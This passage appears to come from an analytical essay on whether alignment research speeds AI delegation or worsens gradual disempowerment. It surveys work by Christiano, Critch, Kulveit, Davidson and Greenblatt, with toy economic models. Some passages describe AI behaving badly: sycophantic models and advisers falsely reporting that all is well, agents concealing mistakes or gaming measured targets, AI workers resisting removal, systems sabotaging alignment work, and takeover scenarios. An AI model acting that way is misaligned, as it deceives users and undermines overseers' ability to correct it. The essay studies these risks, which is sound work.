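Other researchers have tried to replace such guesses with measurements, and some began before ChatGPT appeared. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) used the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general ability that are side effects of safety work. They expected training on users' preferences to have large ones, because users prefer smarter models, and they asked researchers to report a method's effect on capability as well as on safety. They also considered the objection that safety work gives companies a false sense of security and leads them to deploy models earlier. They replied that many companies had no credible safety effort at all, but they warned the field to stay on guard. Their reply is weaker now that the leading developers have safety teams and publicise their work.

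In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely results on safety tests track capability. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by that score matched their rankings on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean that the rankings were identical.

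Two common measures of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 79% and 62% with capability. The average correlation between two capability tests was similar, at 67.5%. Scores on a test of resistance to sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the answer a user seems to want, had a correlation of −67% with capability, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

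These figures tend to support the claim about timing, because much of what the tests count as alignment seems to come with scale. They do not show that alignment research makes models more capable, since a larger model may score higher on MT-Bench without any new alignment work. The sycophancy result supports the claim about harm. A firm that skipped alignment research and waited for a more capable payment agent might get one that made fewer mistakes but was more willing to tell the finance director that the accounts were in order, even if they weren't.

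Some newer methods seem to improve alignment without making models more capable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to a model's early training data improved its alignment with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The method is intended to have a low "safety tax", meaning that it requires little extra engineering and does little harm to performance, because developers are more likely to adopt such methods. A method like this could speed up delegation even if it doesn't speed up capability research, since a customer may buy an agent because it behaves better, even if it is no more capable.

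*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models a fund for alignment research, some of which also advances capability. The more closely the funded work correlates with capability, the more it speeds capability up, and above a critical correlation the fund's approach stops working. This threshold is higher when dangerous deployment is further off and lower when more safety work remains. The paper proposes that the fund pay only for projects safely below the threshold, using the measure of correlation developed by Ren and colleagues. But that measure compares finished models on a test, and it is not obvious how to apply it to a research project that hasn't produced anything yet.

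### Why AI without alignment work would do more harm

The claim about harm starts with people outside the transaction, such as a supplier whose payment goes astray because a firm bought a faulty payment agent. The firm accepted some risk in return for lower costs, but the supplier never agreed to any. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that companies have responded to harm from deployed AI systems with minimal changes, and sometimes with changes that made matters worse. If that is typical, harm to outsiders will not by itself lead companies to withdraw a bad system.

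*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) makes this point even though it warns that people can misuse alignment methods, and it opposes stopping the research. It cites reported suicides that it attributes to missing or faulty alignment in chatbots, and expects the harm to grow as AI acts with less supervision.

Aligning an AI with its operator's intent protects outsiders from accidents but not from harm the operator intends. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more toxic text than GPT-3. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) similarly argues that some alignment techniques may make catastrophes from deliberate misuse more likely, and that whether they are still worth using depends on how much they reduce the danger from misaligned AI.

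A slower kind of harm comes from systems that pursue the wrong target successfully. Christiano (2019) argues in *What failure looks like* that machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which is not always what they want. Clarke summarizes this scenario in *Sam Clarke's Shortform*. AI spreads into law enforcement, manufacturing, logistics and the running of companies, and at first most people become much richer. But developers have trained the systems on targets that are easy to measure, such as positive feedback from an operator. For example, a payment agent trained to reduce suppliers' complaints could do so by paying them on time or by making it harder to complain.

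Christiano added in the comments that he didn't expect such systems to start by doing anything as obvious as killing people, because developers can train a system to avoid outcomes that would look bad on video. He worries that the video would still look fine after things had gone wrong, because the problems would involve facts too complicated for people to follow. The other half of *What failure looks like* is about systems that try to expand their own influence and that spread because they succeed. Military leaders might eventually find that nothing obeys their orders.

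This story looks much like gradual disempowerment. People delegate widely, life improves, and then they find they have lost control. But Christiano wrote it to describe what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if they succeed. Better alignment would prevent the outcome Christiano describes, but not the other one. He accepted that it would also leave some of the dangers Dai raised in reply, such as groups of people using AI to build terrible versions of utopia, but he classed these as separate problems that aligned AI might help to solve.

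*What failure looks like* describes a scenario, but its author thinks people will more likely than not solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on it, doubted that a world with partly aligned AI would last. He expected people either to use fairly well-aligned AI at once to build better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage, or to lose control almost completely. If he is right, early alignment work is especially valuable because it helps determine which of these happens.

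AI systems will also be advisers. In a heavily automated economy, people would need AI to tell them what other AI systems were doing. Christiano thinks most plans to deceive human overseers would pass through stages that even a weaker AI could recognise, if it were trying to help. An adviser trained to please might instead report that all was well, and people could then miss the signs of structural harm. Without alignment work, people would probably still use such advisers, because they would have no other way to keep up.

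People might not be able to correct the mistake. Christiano told AXRP that once people have delegated work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the workers could stop anyone who tried to remove them. Aligned workers presumably wouldn't resist, but people would still depend on them. The difficulty of going back is therefore a reason both to align AI before delegating to it and to delegate slowly.

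### What regulators can demand

In a 2020 ranking of research areas, Critch valued research that makes it harder for companies to call a proposed rule impossible. One commenter on the ranking pointed out that alignment research does the same. If better methods exist, governments can more easily demand that companies stop selling products that do things nobody wants.

Another commenter described how researchers could meet a government requirement that AI systems have some vaguely worded property, such as fairness. They would work out which behaviour counts as fair, use alignment methods to reward the system for it, and use robustness methods to keep the system fair in new conditions. Preference learning and robustness, the two areas that Critch scored lowest, would thus supply much of what a regulator needs. The commenter expected that within a decade this approach could ensure, for instance,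 that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

A commenter who had worked for a maker of medical equipment thought regulators could do a lot without new research. Such a company has to document every step of development and testing before it can sell a device, and the regulator can audit the records and block the sale. Governments could apply the same rules to developers of powerful AI. The argument from regulation is therefore strong for rules about how a system behaves, but weaker for rules about how a company develops and tests it.

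The first of these commenters would agree with Critch if a product that passes a company's internal review and avoids lawsuits were also aligned enough to prevent catastrophe. The market would then supply the alignment that matters, and extra research would do little except speed up release. The commenter did not believe that such a product would be aligned enough. The claims about timing and harm may therefore be most convincing for different kinds of alignment work. Companies will teach a payment agent to recognise a duplicate invoice whether or not academics help them. They have less reason to find out whether the agent conceals mistakes that no customer would notice, so losing that research would do more harm.

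### Choosing alignment work and reforming institutions

Christiano says that improving RLHF isn't automatically worthwhile, and that researchers should justify a project by the failures it would help to prevent. He favours work on rare failures with very high stakes, on getting correct answers to questions that human raters can't judge, and on cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers. *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of whether their techniques would make dangerous misuse easier.

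*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that safety research can achieve only so much alone. Competition draws people and computing away from safety. Much safety research also evaluates risks, which helps only if someone can stop or change a deployment when the results are bad. This is a problem for anyone who defends alignment work by saying that companies will deploy AI regardless, because the more certain deployment is, the less an evaluation can accomplish. It is less of a problem for training methods that improve the deployed system itself.

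Christiano recommends dealing with the dangers that alignment does not address by directly reforming institutions in anticipation of the changes AI will bring. In his exchange with Critch, he called this one of the most important ways to improve the world, but he expected little of it to look like AI research and doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. He also wants AI to become better at tasks that help society govern itself, and suggested that aligned systems could help people negotiate and draft agreements.

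*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reaches a similar recommendation from a much more pessimistic starting point. It argues that no method can guarantee alignment in general, and that aligned systems would not necessarily make society safe. It still supports alignment research, but recommends that governments and funders invest now in institutions that can withstand disruption by AI, because waiting for alignment to succeed could delay measures that people already need.

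## The view that delegating to aligned AI protects human influence

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, disputes the assumption, held by many people who want stronger institutions, that humans lose control when they hand decisions to AI. He expects that humans will eventually do almost none of the work or decision-making, and thinks that would be good if the AI were well aligned. Investors in a venture capital fund already let someone else choose the investments so that they end up with more money to spend as they like. Davidson set out his view in rough notes after spending a couple of days with *Gradual Disempowerment*.

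### Income, culture and government without human labour

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose economic power once firms stop needing their labour. Davidson agrees that human wages will disappear, but points out that people also own shares, land and businesses. If AI does all the work for no pay, all the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, he expects competition to push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly add computers and run more AI workers on them. The systems would then have nothing left to save. If they still earned more than they cost to run, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people.

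Another participant objected that, by this reasoning, no company could grow, because competition would bring its revenue down to its costs. In practice some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting lead, and AI systems might do the same. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, but thought they might come close.

On culture, Davidson argues that AI may make most of what people watch and read, but people with money will still choose what to buy. He says those who let AI exploit their weaknesses will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. Jan Kulveit replied that culture forms people's preferences, so whoever produces most of it partly decides what people want. He pointed to people in India and Pakistan who have very little money but influence right-wing debate in the United States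 through anonymous Twitter accounts. Davidson answered that humans will own the AI that produces culture, so it matters which humans own it.

Davidson finds it hardest to see how the people at the top could lose power. A few countries and a few companies lead in AI, and he thinks dozens of people control them. If researchers have solved alignment, these leaders can ask a truthful adviser far more capable than any human whether their current course will lead to disaster. They also deal with the same rivals repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep than in a single encounter. Davidson asks critics for concrete cases in which competition would force these leaders to accept their own ruin, and says he hasn't found any convincing ones.

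He also thinks human control has drawbacks that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out. In his view, people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and letting them make big decisions when better-motivated and more competent AI is available is like letting a ten-year-old make them. He thinks refusing to hand control to AI could therefore be a grave mistake. He accepts that all humans could lose power even if technical alignment is solved, but guesses, without offering a calculation, that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

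### The strategy-stealing assumption

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who raised similar objections in comments on *Gradual Disempowerment*, relies on a more exact argument for why people would keep their influence, from Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much as the AI, and humans should keep 99% of the total. Christiano credits this reasoning to Jessica Taylor. The argument assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to gain long-term influence, people have an equivalent one that works equally well for them.

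Greenblatt applies the idea to a world in which everyone has aligned AI:

1. People begin with some capital or other influence.
2. Each person has an AI that faithfully represents them. AI makes representation so cheap that it can cover small decisions as well as large ones.
3. Each person's AI can use any effective strategy that a competitor's AI uses.
4. Everyone's holdings therefore grow at about the same rate, and each person can expect to keep the same share, as far as they save their income instead of spending it.

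Suppose Ana has $900,000, Ben has $100,000, and each has an aligned AI that earns 10% a year. If both reinvest everything, Ben will still own 10% of their combined wealth in thirty years. To keep that share, his AI only needs to match the return that Ana's earns.

Now suppose each spends $8,000 a year on living costs. That takes less than a tenth of Ana's return in the first year but four-fifths of Ben's. After thirty years Ana has about $14.4 million and Ben about $429,000. Ben has about four times what he started with, but his share has fallen from 10% to 3%. Had he started with less than $80,000, his living costs would have exceeded his returns and he would eventually have run out of money. With no capital, he would have had nothing for even a faithful AI to invest, and any influence would have had to come from another source, such as a vote or a payment from the state.

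By this argument, delegating to aligned AI preserves whatever distribution of wealth exists when AI takes over the work, which offers little to a payment clerk whose main asset was the ability to do the job.

The assumption can also fail for people who do have capital. One of Christiano's readers, reviewing its weaknesses, noted that humans want to stay alive, stay sane and stay in touch with the world, while an AI competing only for influence need not spend resources on any of these. Small groups have less reason than large ones to contribute to things that benefit everyone, such as preventing extinction, so they may gain by leaving that work to others. Joe Carlsmith has argued that values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering may lose out to "locust-like" values that favour growth for its own sake.

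Greenblatt thinks most of these costs would be manageable. He expects that unrestricted industry running on fusion power would heat the Earth until the oceans boiled. But he thinks protecting people wouldn't be very expensive, especially if they were willing to become emulated minds on computers. He accepts that such industry could destroy most of the natural world. People in this future might keep their share of influence but lose much that they cared about.

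In 2019, Wei Dai argued that an AI that defers to its user's immediate wishes will also defer to the user's mistakes, and may be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for the user to understand. Christiano replied that he meant broad wishes, such as acquiring flexible influence or making money and keeping control of it. Dai suspected him of assuming narrow wishes when arguing that such an AI is safe and broad ones when arguing that it can compete, which Christiano denied. The AI he had in mind would learn from a still smarter AI's judgement about which resources are useful, and would apply that knowledge for the user. It would have to understand what its user would want in situations the user could not follow, so a payment agent that follows instructions would not be enough.

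### Competition between aligned systems

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, called Greenblatt's objection a good one and accepted that solving alignment might be sufficient. He doubts it because competition occurs at so many levels. Even if every party has an excellent adviser, getting out of a race requires an agreement, which imposes some burden. People may be fine if that burden is light, but if it is heavy, they could walk into the trap "with eyes wide open".

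Duvenaud says an answer to one empirical question would change his mind: do problems that require cooperation get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter at the same time? He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race. But they might also rush to be the first to commit to positions they couldn't back down from, and a state with a weaker diplomat might refuse a complicated deal for fear that it would eventually lose its power as a result.

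In another of Duvenaud's examples, monkeys live in a valuable forest next to a city, and some of them have human representatives who argue sincerely for their interests. The representatives can't always take part in the city's economy as freely as other humans do, so they become a small and weak group. Companies keep bidding for the land, and even monkeys with savings in index funds eventually have to sell, then go broke paying rent. Greenblatt's assumption would fail here because the representatives can't use the strategies that make other people rich. Duvenaud invites people to point out where the analogy breaks down, and one obvious difference is that the monkeys never owned the city.

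Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, is more certain than Duvenaud. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he imagines that everyone has a superintelligent AI that obeys only them. He argues that people who let their AI gather resources and act without waiting for approval will do better at reaching their goals and will beat those who refuse. He therefore expects many owners to make their AI fully independent, after which human ownership will mean little.

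One participant in the discussion with Greenblatt reduced this to a contest between two teams of people and AI. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same but requires that its humans stay in charge. The participant predicted that if only the more powerful team survives, it will be Team A, and its humans will no longer be in power.

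Greenblatt replied that with alignment solved, team B's AI could compete in the same way as team A's and still let its humans decide how to use what it won. B would then have almost a 50% chance of winning with its humans in control. He also considered the case without a solution, where B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead and has to spend one month on safety. B still finishes first in a third of cases. If that month's work has a 50% chance of success, B's humans win and keep control in one case in six. On these numbers, which are only illustrative, having good alignment methods in advance would roughly triple B's chances, so alignment research would help the people who most want to keep control.

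Other commenters turned to wages. With $10,000 a month, one company might employ a human and five AI workers while its competitor employs ten AI workers, and investors would prefer the competitor. Greenblatt accepts that people might all lose their jobs quickly, but he distinguishes this from losing control and says that what matters is who gets to spend the profits. Feeding everyone on Earth costs about 1% of the world's output, so the people in control could keep everyone else alive at little cost. One commenter replied that keeping everyone as comfortable as they are today would take closer to 100% of output, and that this share would become small only as AI made the economy much larger.

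### Whose wishes an aligned AI would follow

Kulveit thinks some of this disagreement comes from the word "aligned". He uses it to mean AI that does what its developer wants and approves, and that handles conflicts between the developer's wishes in a way that "is not egregiously bad". He says gradual disempowerment could still happen with such AI, but agrees that it could not if "aligned" means acting on what all of humanity would want after ideal reflection. Davidson says that even under Kulveit's modest definition, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power, so the dispute isn't only about words.

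They also disagree about whom the AI would serve. Kulveit expects a government's AI to follow the interests of the state as an institution, and thinks that presidents and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in about the 13th century. Early kings had a lot of say in the collection and could use the money. Today's king has almost no say, although officials still collect the money in his name. Kulveit adds that if the AI obeyed a president personally, the country would be turning from a republic into a dictatorship, and both the state and the citizens would resist.

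A commenter objected that English kings did not lose their powers slowly and unnoticed. Charles I was executed, Parliament's supporters overthrew James II, and later kings gave up authority partly because they knew what had happened to others. The example shows that formal authority can outlast real power, but it is weaker evidence that people at the top would fail to notice the change. Davidson asks why leaders who saw it coming wouldn't just adjust the AI's goals.

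Kulveit also questioned how safe it would be to live on capital, since property is worth something only while the state enforces the owner's rights. Davidson replied that this is already true. A commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf said that a worker who loses their savings can go back to work, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. The same commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, so even a good AI adviser could not have helped them share in those companies' growth. Another commenter doubted that such restrictions would help AI systems gain on humans, since the same laws would restrict AI systems at least as much. Davidson thought the restrictions would concentrate wealth among those allowed to invest.

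All this assumes that people would ask for good advice and follow it. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes describes himself as torn. His optimistic side agrees with Greenblatt that a person whose AI predicts a disaster will ask how to prevent it. His pessimistic side believes in a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": AI that satisfies the preferences of unwise people won't make them wise. He gives several examples:

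- If an AI became known for talking religious fundamentalists out of their faith, fundamentalists would stop using it.
- Hugo Chávez, as president of Venezuela, could have asked the world's best economists about price controls, and they would have told him the controls would do harm. He didn't ask, didn't listen, or wanted something other than what was best for the country.
- Someone who badly wants a conclusion to be true could watch AI systems debate it and come away with better excuses for believing it.
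- Early in the pandemic, US officials made it illegal to carry out some COVID tests. Byrnes doubts that anyone asked whether this was a good idea. Junior staff probably asked what the standard procedure was, and senior staff asked which decision was least likely to embarrass them.

In each case an assistant could do what its user wanted and still leave the user, or everyone else, worse off. Byrnes therefore rejects the inference that AI assistants must have been misaligned if the people using them end up miserable or dead. People want things that conflict, such as avoiding a disaster and not having to question their beliefs, and no assistant can satisfy both. A developer could build AI that favours the wishes people would endorse on reflection. But unwise people would still decide whether to use it, and humans would have less control because it would steer its users as well as serve them.

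Kulveit reached similar conclusions in earlier work on what he calls the self-unalignment problem. He thinks an AI that starts from a person's conflicting values and keeps refining them could end up with almost any values, including very bad ones. He also says existing AI systems already do a lot of this extrapolation, with results that sometimes seem surprisingly sane.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) raises a related problem. It argues that even a correctly specified welfare goal gives an AI little reason not to take away people's power to overrule it. It cites Alexis de Tocqueville, the 19th-century political writer, who imagined a mild government that looked after its people and kept them "in perpetual childhood". Davidson cares mainly about whether decisions are good for people and are what they would have wanted. Someone who thinks people should be able to govern themselves, even badly,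 could accept all his predictions and still object to the result.

### Losing influence to AI and losing it to a few people

*Gradual disempowerment* can refer to two outcomes that people often conflate. All humans might lose influence, including presidents and the owners of AI companies, or most humans might lose it to a small group who keep or increase theirs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent if people have no realistic way to regain their influence, even if they are still numerous and prosperous. The paper acknowledges that its measure of human agency does not show how influence is distributed among people.

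Most of Davidson's objections concern the loss of influence by all humans, and they give much less reason to rule out the concentration of influence among a few people.

| Davidson's objection | If the fear is that all humans lose influence | If the fear is that most lose it to a few |
|---|---|---|
| Humans will own the capital | A strong reply, if property rights hold | A weak reply, because a small fraction of people would own most of it |
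| Governments can tax AI income | Keeps wealth in human hands | Helps only if those in power choose to share the money |
| Truthful advisers will warn leaders | Lets leaders protect themselves | Leaders may protect only themselves |
| Few people need to coordinate | Makes agreement easier | Lets them agree without everyone else |

Davidson largely accepts this. He agrees that a state which no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to look after them, and says that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment involve either misaligned AI or power concentrated among a few humans. Greenblatt likewise says the typical person shouldn't find his argument reassuring. Both accept much of the worry about ordinary people's influence but think *Gradual Disempowerment* is wrong to extend it to everyone.

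*Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* warns that even AI that reliably does what its operators want could produce states that are unaccountable to their citizens and more stable and totalitarian than any before. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought said that gradual changes, as well as deliberate coups, could give a small elite control over the world's main political and economic decisions. Duvenaud thinks the distinction between gradual change and deliberate coups blurs when change is slow. Someone who founds a company or a political party may be grabbing power or just trying not to fall behind.

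The cheap AI representatives that Greenblatt describes might help ordinary citizens to resist, but only if citizens can get good ones. Duvenaud expects governments to keep the most capable AI for themselves, because they won't want citizens to have systems that could organise a coup or an effective protest. If so, aligned AI would preserve the influence of people who have access to it and weaken everyone else's.

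This affects the last step in the argument that alignment progress raises structural risk. Davidson gives good reasons to think that delegating to well-aligned AI would be fairly safe if the risk is that no human will have influence. But the risk may instead be that the finance director's firm, its shareholders and the government will no longer need most people, and better alignment removes one of the practical obstacles to that.

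### The danger of partly aligned AI

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment of all humans is most plausible at an intermediate level of alignment. Badly misaligned AI might seize power suddenly, while well-aligned AI would protect the people it served. AI between these extremes might never seek power but still fail to tell people the whole truth or fully represent their interests, and competition could push people to rely on it anyway. This resembles Krueger's "ditch of danger", though Krueger doesn't think well-aligned AI is safe.

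To test his view, Davidson tried to write the most convincing story of this kind. In it, about 20 companies in several rival countries build leading AI systems, and hundreds more adapt them for customers. People come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term risks. They also adopt beliefs that justify their actions, such as the idea that AI deserves to inherit the future. To stay competitive, everyone has to use systems that return a little value to them and divert more than 99% to the systems' own aims. Some people see what is happening, but others treat their warnings as attacks. Davidson found the story coherent but thought such large changes were unlikely.

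Davidson then tried a version of the story in which alignment is fully solved. Companies know how to make truthful AI but don't sell it, because the truth makes them look bad and customers prefer flattery. They may also deceive themselves about what they are selling. The few people who insist on truthful AI keep their money, but they own less than 1% of the world's wealth and would be outvoted if people voted on how to use the rest. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, although he still thought companies and their employees would have strong reasons to keep truthful systems for their own use. His story depends on much the same human failings as Byrnes's examples.

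Partial alignment might not last long enough to matter. Davidson expects millions of AI systems, thinking over a hundred times faster than humans, to work on alignment. If they are aligned well enough to make real progress, each generation can help align the next one better. If they aren't, they may sabotage the work. Or they may just do it badly without hiding it, in which case he thinks people would probably notice.

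A commenter who tried to describe Kulveit's position gave reasons to doubt this. An AI could pass every available test and still have faults that appear only over many years. Companies might also build systems that are very good at profitable tasks but poor at studying slow social harm, because that skill is less profitable and harder to train. Davidson's argument is strongest if skill at alignment research comes automatically with general ability.

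### What its holders recommend

Davidson opposes rules that would stop AI from replacing people even after strong evidence that it is deeply aligned. Without that evidence, he would want humans to remain the ultimate owners of any company that AI runs. He also suggests that governments use taxes on AI to give everyone capital, which people would have to invest and could spend only the returns from. This would give people like Ben a starting share and an income that didn't depend on the government renewing it each year.

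Davidson would leave most other work on gradual disempowerment until the problems start to appear. He considers it more urgent to prepare for AI takeovers and AI-assisted coups, because they may leave no time to respond. A slow change would give people time to understand it, and they could use powerful AI to help. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. A war or financial crisis might let people reverse course, but it might also push governments to hastily hand more authority to AI, so Davidson's advice to wait is risky too.

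Mowshowitz sees some merit in asking aligned AI to solve the problem, and prefers this to asking AI to solve alignment. He wouldn't make it the main plan, because people may already have taken steps they can't undo, such as giving everyone access to extremely capable systems.

Another critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends working directly on three conditions that would keep humans in control: AI that doesn't lie egregiously or tamper with measurements, no strong property rights for AI until people are confident that it shares human values, and no global war. Hadshar is more concerned with how humans divide power among themselves. She favours AI tools that help people understand what is happening in the world. She also wants several branches of government to have access to the best systems, so that a president, for instance, couldn't rely on much better AI than the legislature and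 courts have.

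## How greater reliability changes when and how much AI is deployed

When AI payment agents make fewer mistakes, a finance director can adopt one sooner, give it more of the work, check it less, or change nothing and lose less money to errors. People who think alignment research speeds up delegation and people who think it mainly prevents accidents are making different guesses about that choice. Economists and political scientists have modeled this choice, and older technologies such as cars provide some evidence about it.

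### A fixed standard or a trade-off

In his 2020 exchange with Christiano, Critch assumed that firms deploy a system once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, so research changes when they deploy but not the quality of what they deploy. Christiano found it more plausible that firms weigh several traits together. They might, for instance, deploy a system when the sum of its reliability and speed reaches some total. A gain in reliability would then lead firms to deploy more reliable but somewhat slower systems than they otherwise would have.

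Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real deployment decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Neither offered data on how firms make these decisions.

Some simple algebra shows how much depends on the answer. It is only an illustration, and neither Critch nor Christiano proposed it. Suppose a firm scores each payment agent by multiplying its reliability by a weight *w* and adding points for everything else the firm values, such as speed and low cost. The firm buys when the score reaches a set total. Without the extra research, reliability grows by *g* points a year and the other value by *v* points, so the score grows by *wg* + *v* a year. The research then adds *a* points of reliability, which raises the score by *wa* at once. The firm therefore buys sooner by

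*wa* / (*wg* + *v*) years.

By buying sooner, the firm misses some of the improvement that would have happened anyway, *g* points for each year saved. After subtracting this from *a*, the agent is still more reliable on the day of purchase by

*av* / (*wg* + *v*) points.

If *v* is 0, the whole gain goes into an earlier date and none into reliability, which is Critch's case. If *w* is 1 and *g*, *v* and *a* are all 4, the firm buys half a year sooner and gets an agent that is 2 points more reliable. The agent is also 2 points worse in other respects, as Christiano expected. Keeping *g*, *v* and *a* at 4 and changing only the weight gives these results:

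| Weight on reliability (*w*) | Deployment comes sooner by | Deployed agent is more reliable by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 years | 3.2 points |
| 1 | 0.5 years | 2 points |
| 9 | 0.9 years | 0.4 points |

So Critch can allow for other improvements in AI, as long as firms care about reliability far more than about anything else. The table also implies, oddly, that alignment research most improves the quality of deployed systems at the firms that care least about reliability, because those firms would have deployed at about the same time anyway.

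Critch compares systems on the day of deployment, but the research looks better if they are compared on a fixed date. With *v* at 0 and *g* and *a* at 4, the firm gets its agent a year early at the usual standard. If the vendor keeps improving the agent and the research gain lasts, then a year later the agent is 4 points more reliable than the one the firm would otherwise just have bought. Suppliers face an extra year of errors at the old rate, then fewer errors after that. This may be worthwhile if the worry is misdirected payments, but it is less attractive if the worry is that governments need the year to prepare.

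The weight depends on who pays for failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model and the firms that use it. Failures cost those firms money, so they will pay more for a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety. But harm to outsiders gives the firms no such reason to pay more unless it also costs them money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

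How a government changes these incentives may affect the pace of delegation. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, audits and fines raise spending on safety but reduce the profits from using AI, which might slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, at public expense. Someone who wants safer agents and slower delegation should therefore prefer fines. The paper models the firms as alike and leaves for later work the possibility that firms with AI drive out their competitors, which is one of the main ways Kulveit and colleagues expect delegation to spread.

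### How much work the system gets

The algebra treats deployment as a single purchase, but a firm also decides how many tasks to hand over. The total number of failures is the number of tasks multiplied by the failure rate. Suppose firms give payment agents 1 million tasks a year and 2% go wrong, for a total of 20,000 failures. Research then halves the failure rate to 1%. Failures fall to 15,000 if firms respond by delegating 1.5 million tasks, but rise to 30,000 if they delegate 3 million.

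Failures rise only if the number of tasks more than doubles. Delegation rises in both examples, so people do less of the work whether accidents rise or fall. With 1.5 million tasks, a regulator who counted errors would report a 25% fall, but delegation would have risen by 50%, which matters to anyone worried about human dependence on AI. Accident harm and structural risk can therefore move in opposite directions, so evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

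Better AI doesn't always lead to more delegation, though. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) describes an exception to existing economic models, which it says imply that improving AI raises its use or at worst leaves it unchanged. A firm whose controls have not kept up may give a more capable agent wider authority, for example over more of its accounts, and an attacker who hijacks the agent can then do more damage. If breaches are costly enough, this danger can grow faster than the productivity gain, and the firm does better to deploy less. The result concerns capability more than alignment. Making agents harder to hijack would presumably remove part of this reason to deploy less, which fits the view that safety research speeds delegation.

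A firm may also have reason to leave decisions with people even when AI would decide better. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studies an organisation that can give a decision to an employee or to an AI. The AI's choice is closer to what the organisation wants. But the employee, who can find out with some effort how good the options are, has less reason to do so if the AI will decide.

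Suppose a payments clerk can phone a supplier and learn that its bank details have changed. If an AI agent decides every payment regardless of what the clerk learns, the clerk may stop calling. A finance director who values the calls may therefore leave the final decision with the clerk and accept some worse choices. Athey and colleagues find that an organisation in this position is also likely to invest less in the AI's reliability, and may adopt a biased AI.

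This makes the effect of reliability research harder to predict. Critch and Christiano both describe firms responding to improvements in reliability. Athey and colleagues treat reliability as partly the organisation's own choice, and argue that a highly reliable AI can have a hidden drawback. Their argument depends on people being able to learn things that the AI can't. Once an AI agent can phone the supplier itself, the firm no longer needs to motivate the clerk to find things out, and further gains in ability could suddenly shift authority to the AI even though earlier gains had not.

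### Evidence on risk compensation

Economists call it risk compensation when people respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously. The best-known study is Sam Peltzman's, from 1975. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, by the economist Philip Trammell, Peltzman found that drivers largely cancelled out the car-safety improvements of the time by driving more dangerously. Later studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, apparently provide especially strong evidence of a large effect.

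Racing drivers are unusual, however. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* says that risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of a safety technology without eliminating it, as with seatbelts and bicycle helmets. Trammell suggests that the difference depends on how much people gain by taking risks. A racing driver who goes slightly faster is often much more likely to win, whereas an airline pilot who flew as recklessly as possible would save passengers only a few minutes and perhaps a little money on the ticket.

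In a simple version of Trammell's model, an AI laboratory chooses a level of capability, *C*, after other people have done an amount of safety work, *S*. The laboratory values a world without its AI at 1, a world with the AI and no catastrophe at 1 + *C*, and a catastrophe at 0. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is *e* to the power −*C*/*S*, so it falls as the AI becomes more capable and rises with safety work. The laboratory's best choice is to deploy nothing until *S* exceeds 1, and then to set *C* equal to *S* − 1. The last column of the table shows the results if the laboratory can't usefully raise *C* above 3.

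| Safety work (*S*) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe, no limit on capability | The same chance, with capability limited to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 42% | 69% |
| 30 | 38% | 90% |

Without a limit, safety work raises the danger. Increasing it from 2 to 4 makes each unit of capability much less dangerous, but the laboratory responds by tripling capability. With a limit, safety work first raises the danger and then lowers it. Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than now. Once flying was safe enough to be popular, further safety work greatly reduced the risk of each flight.

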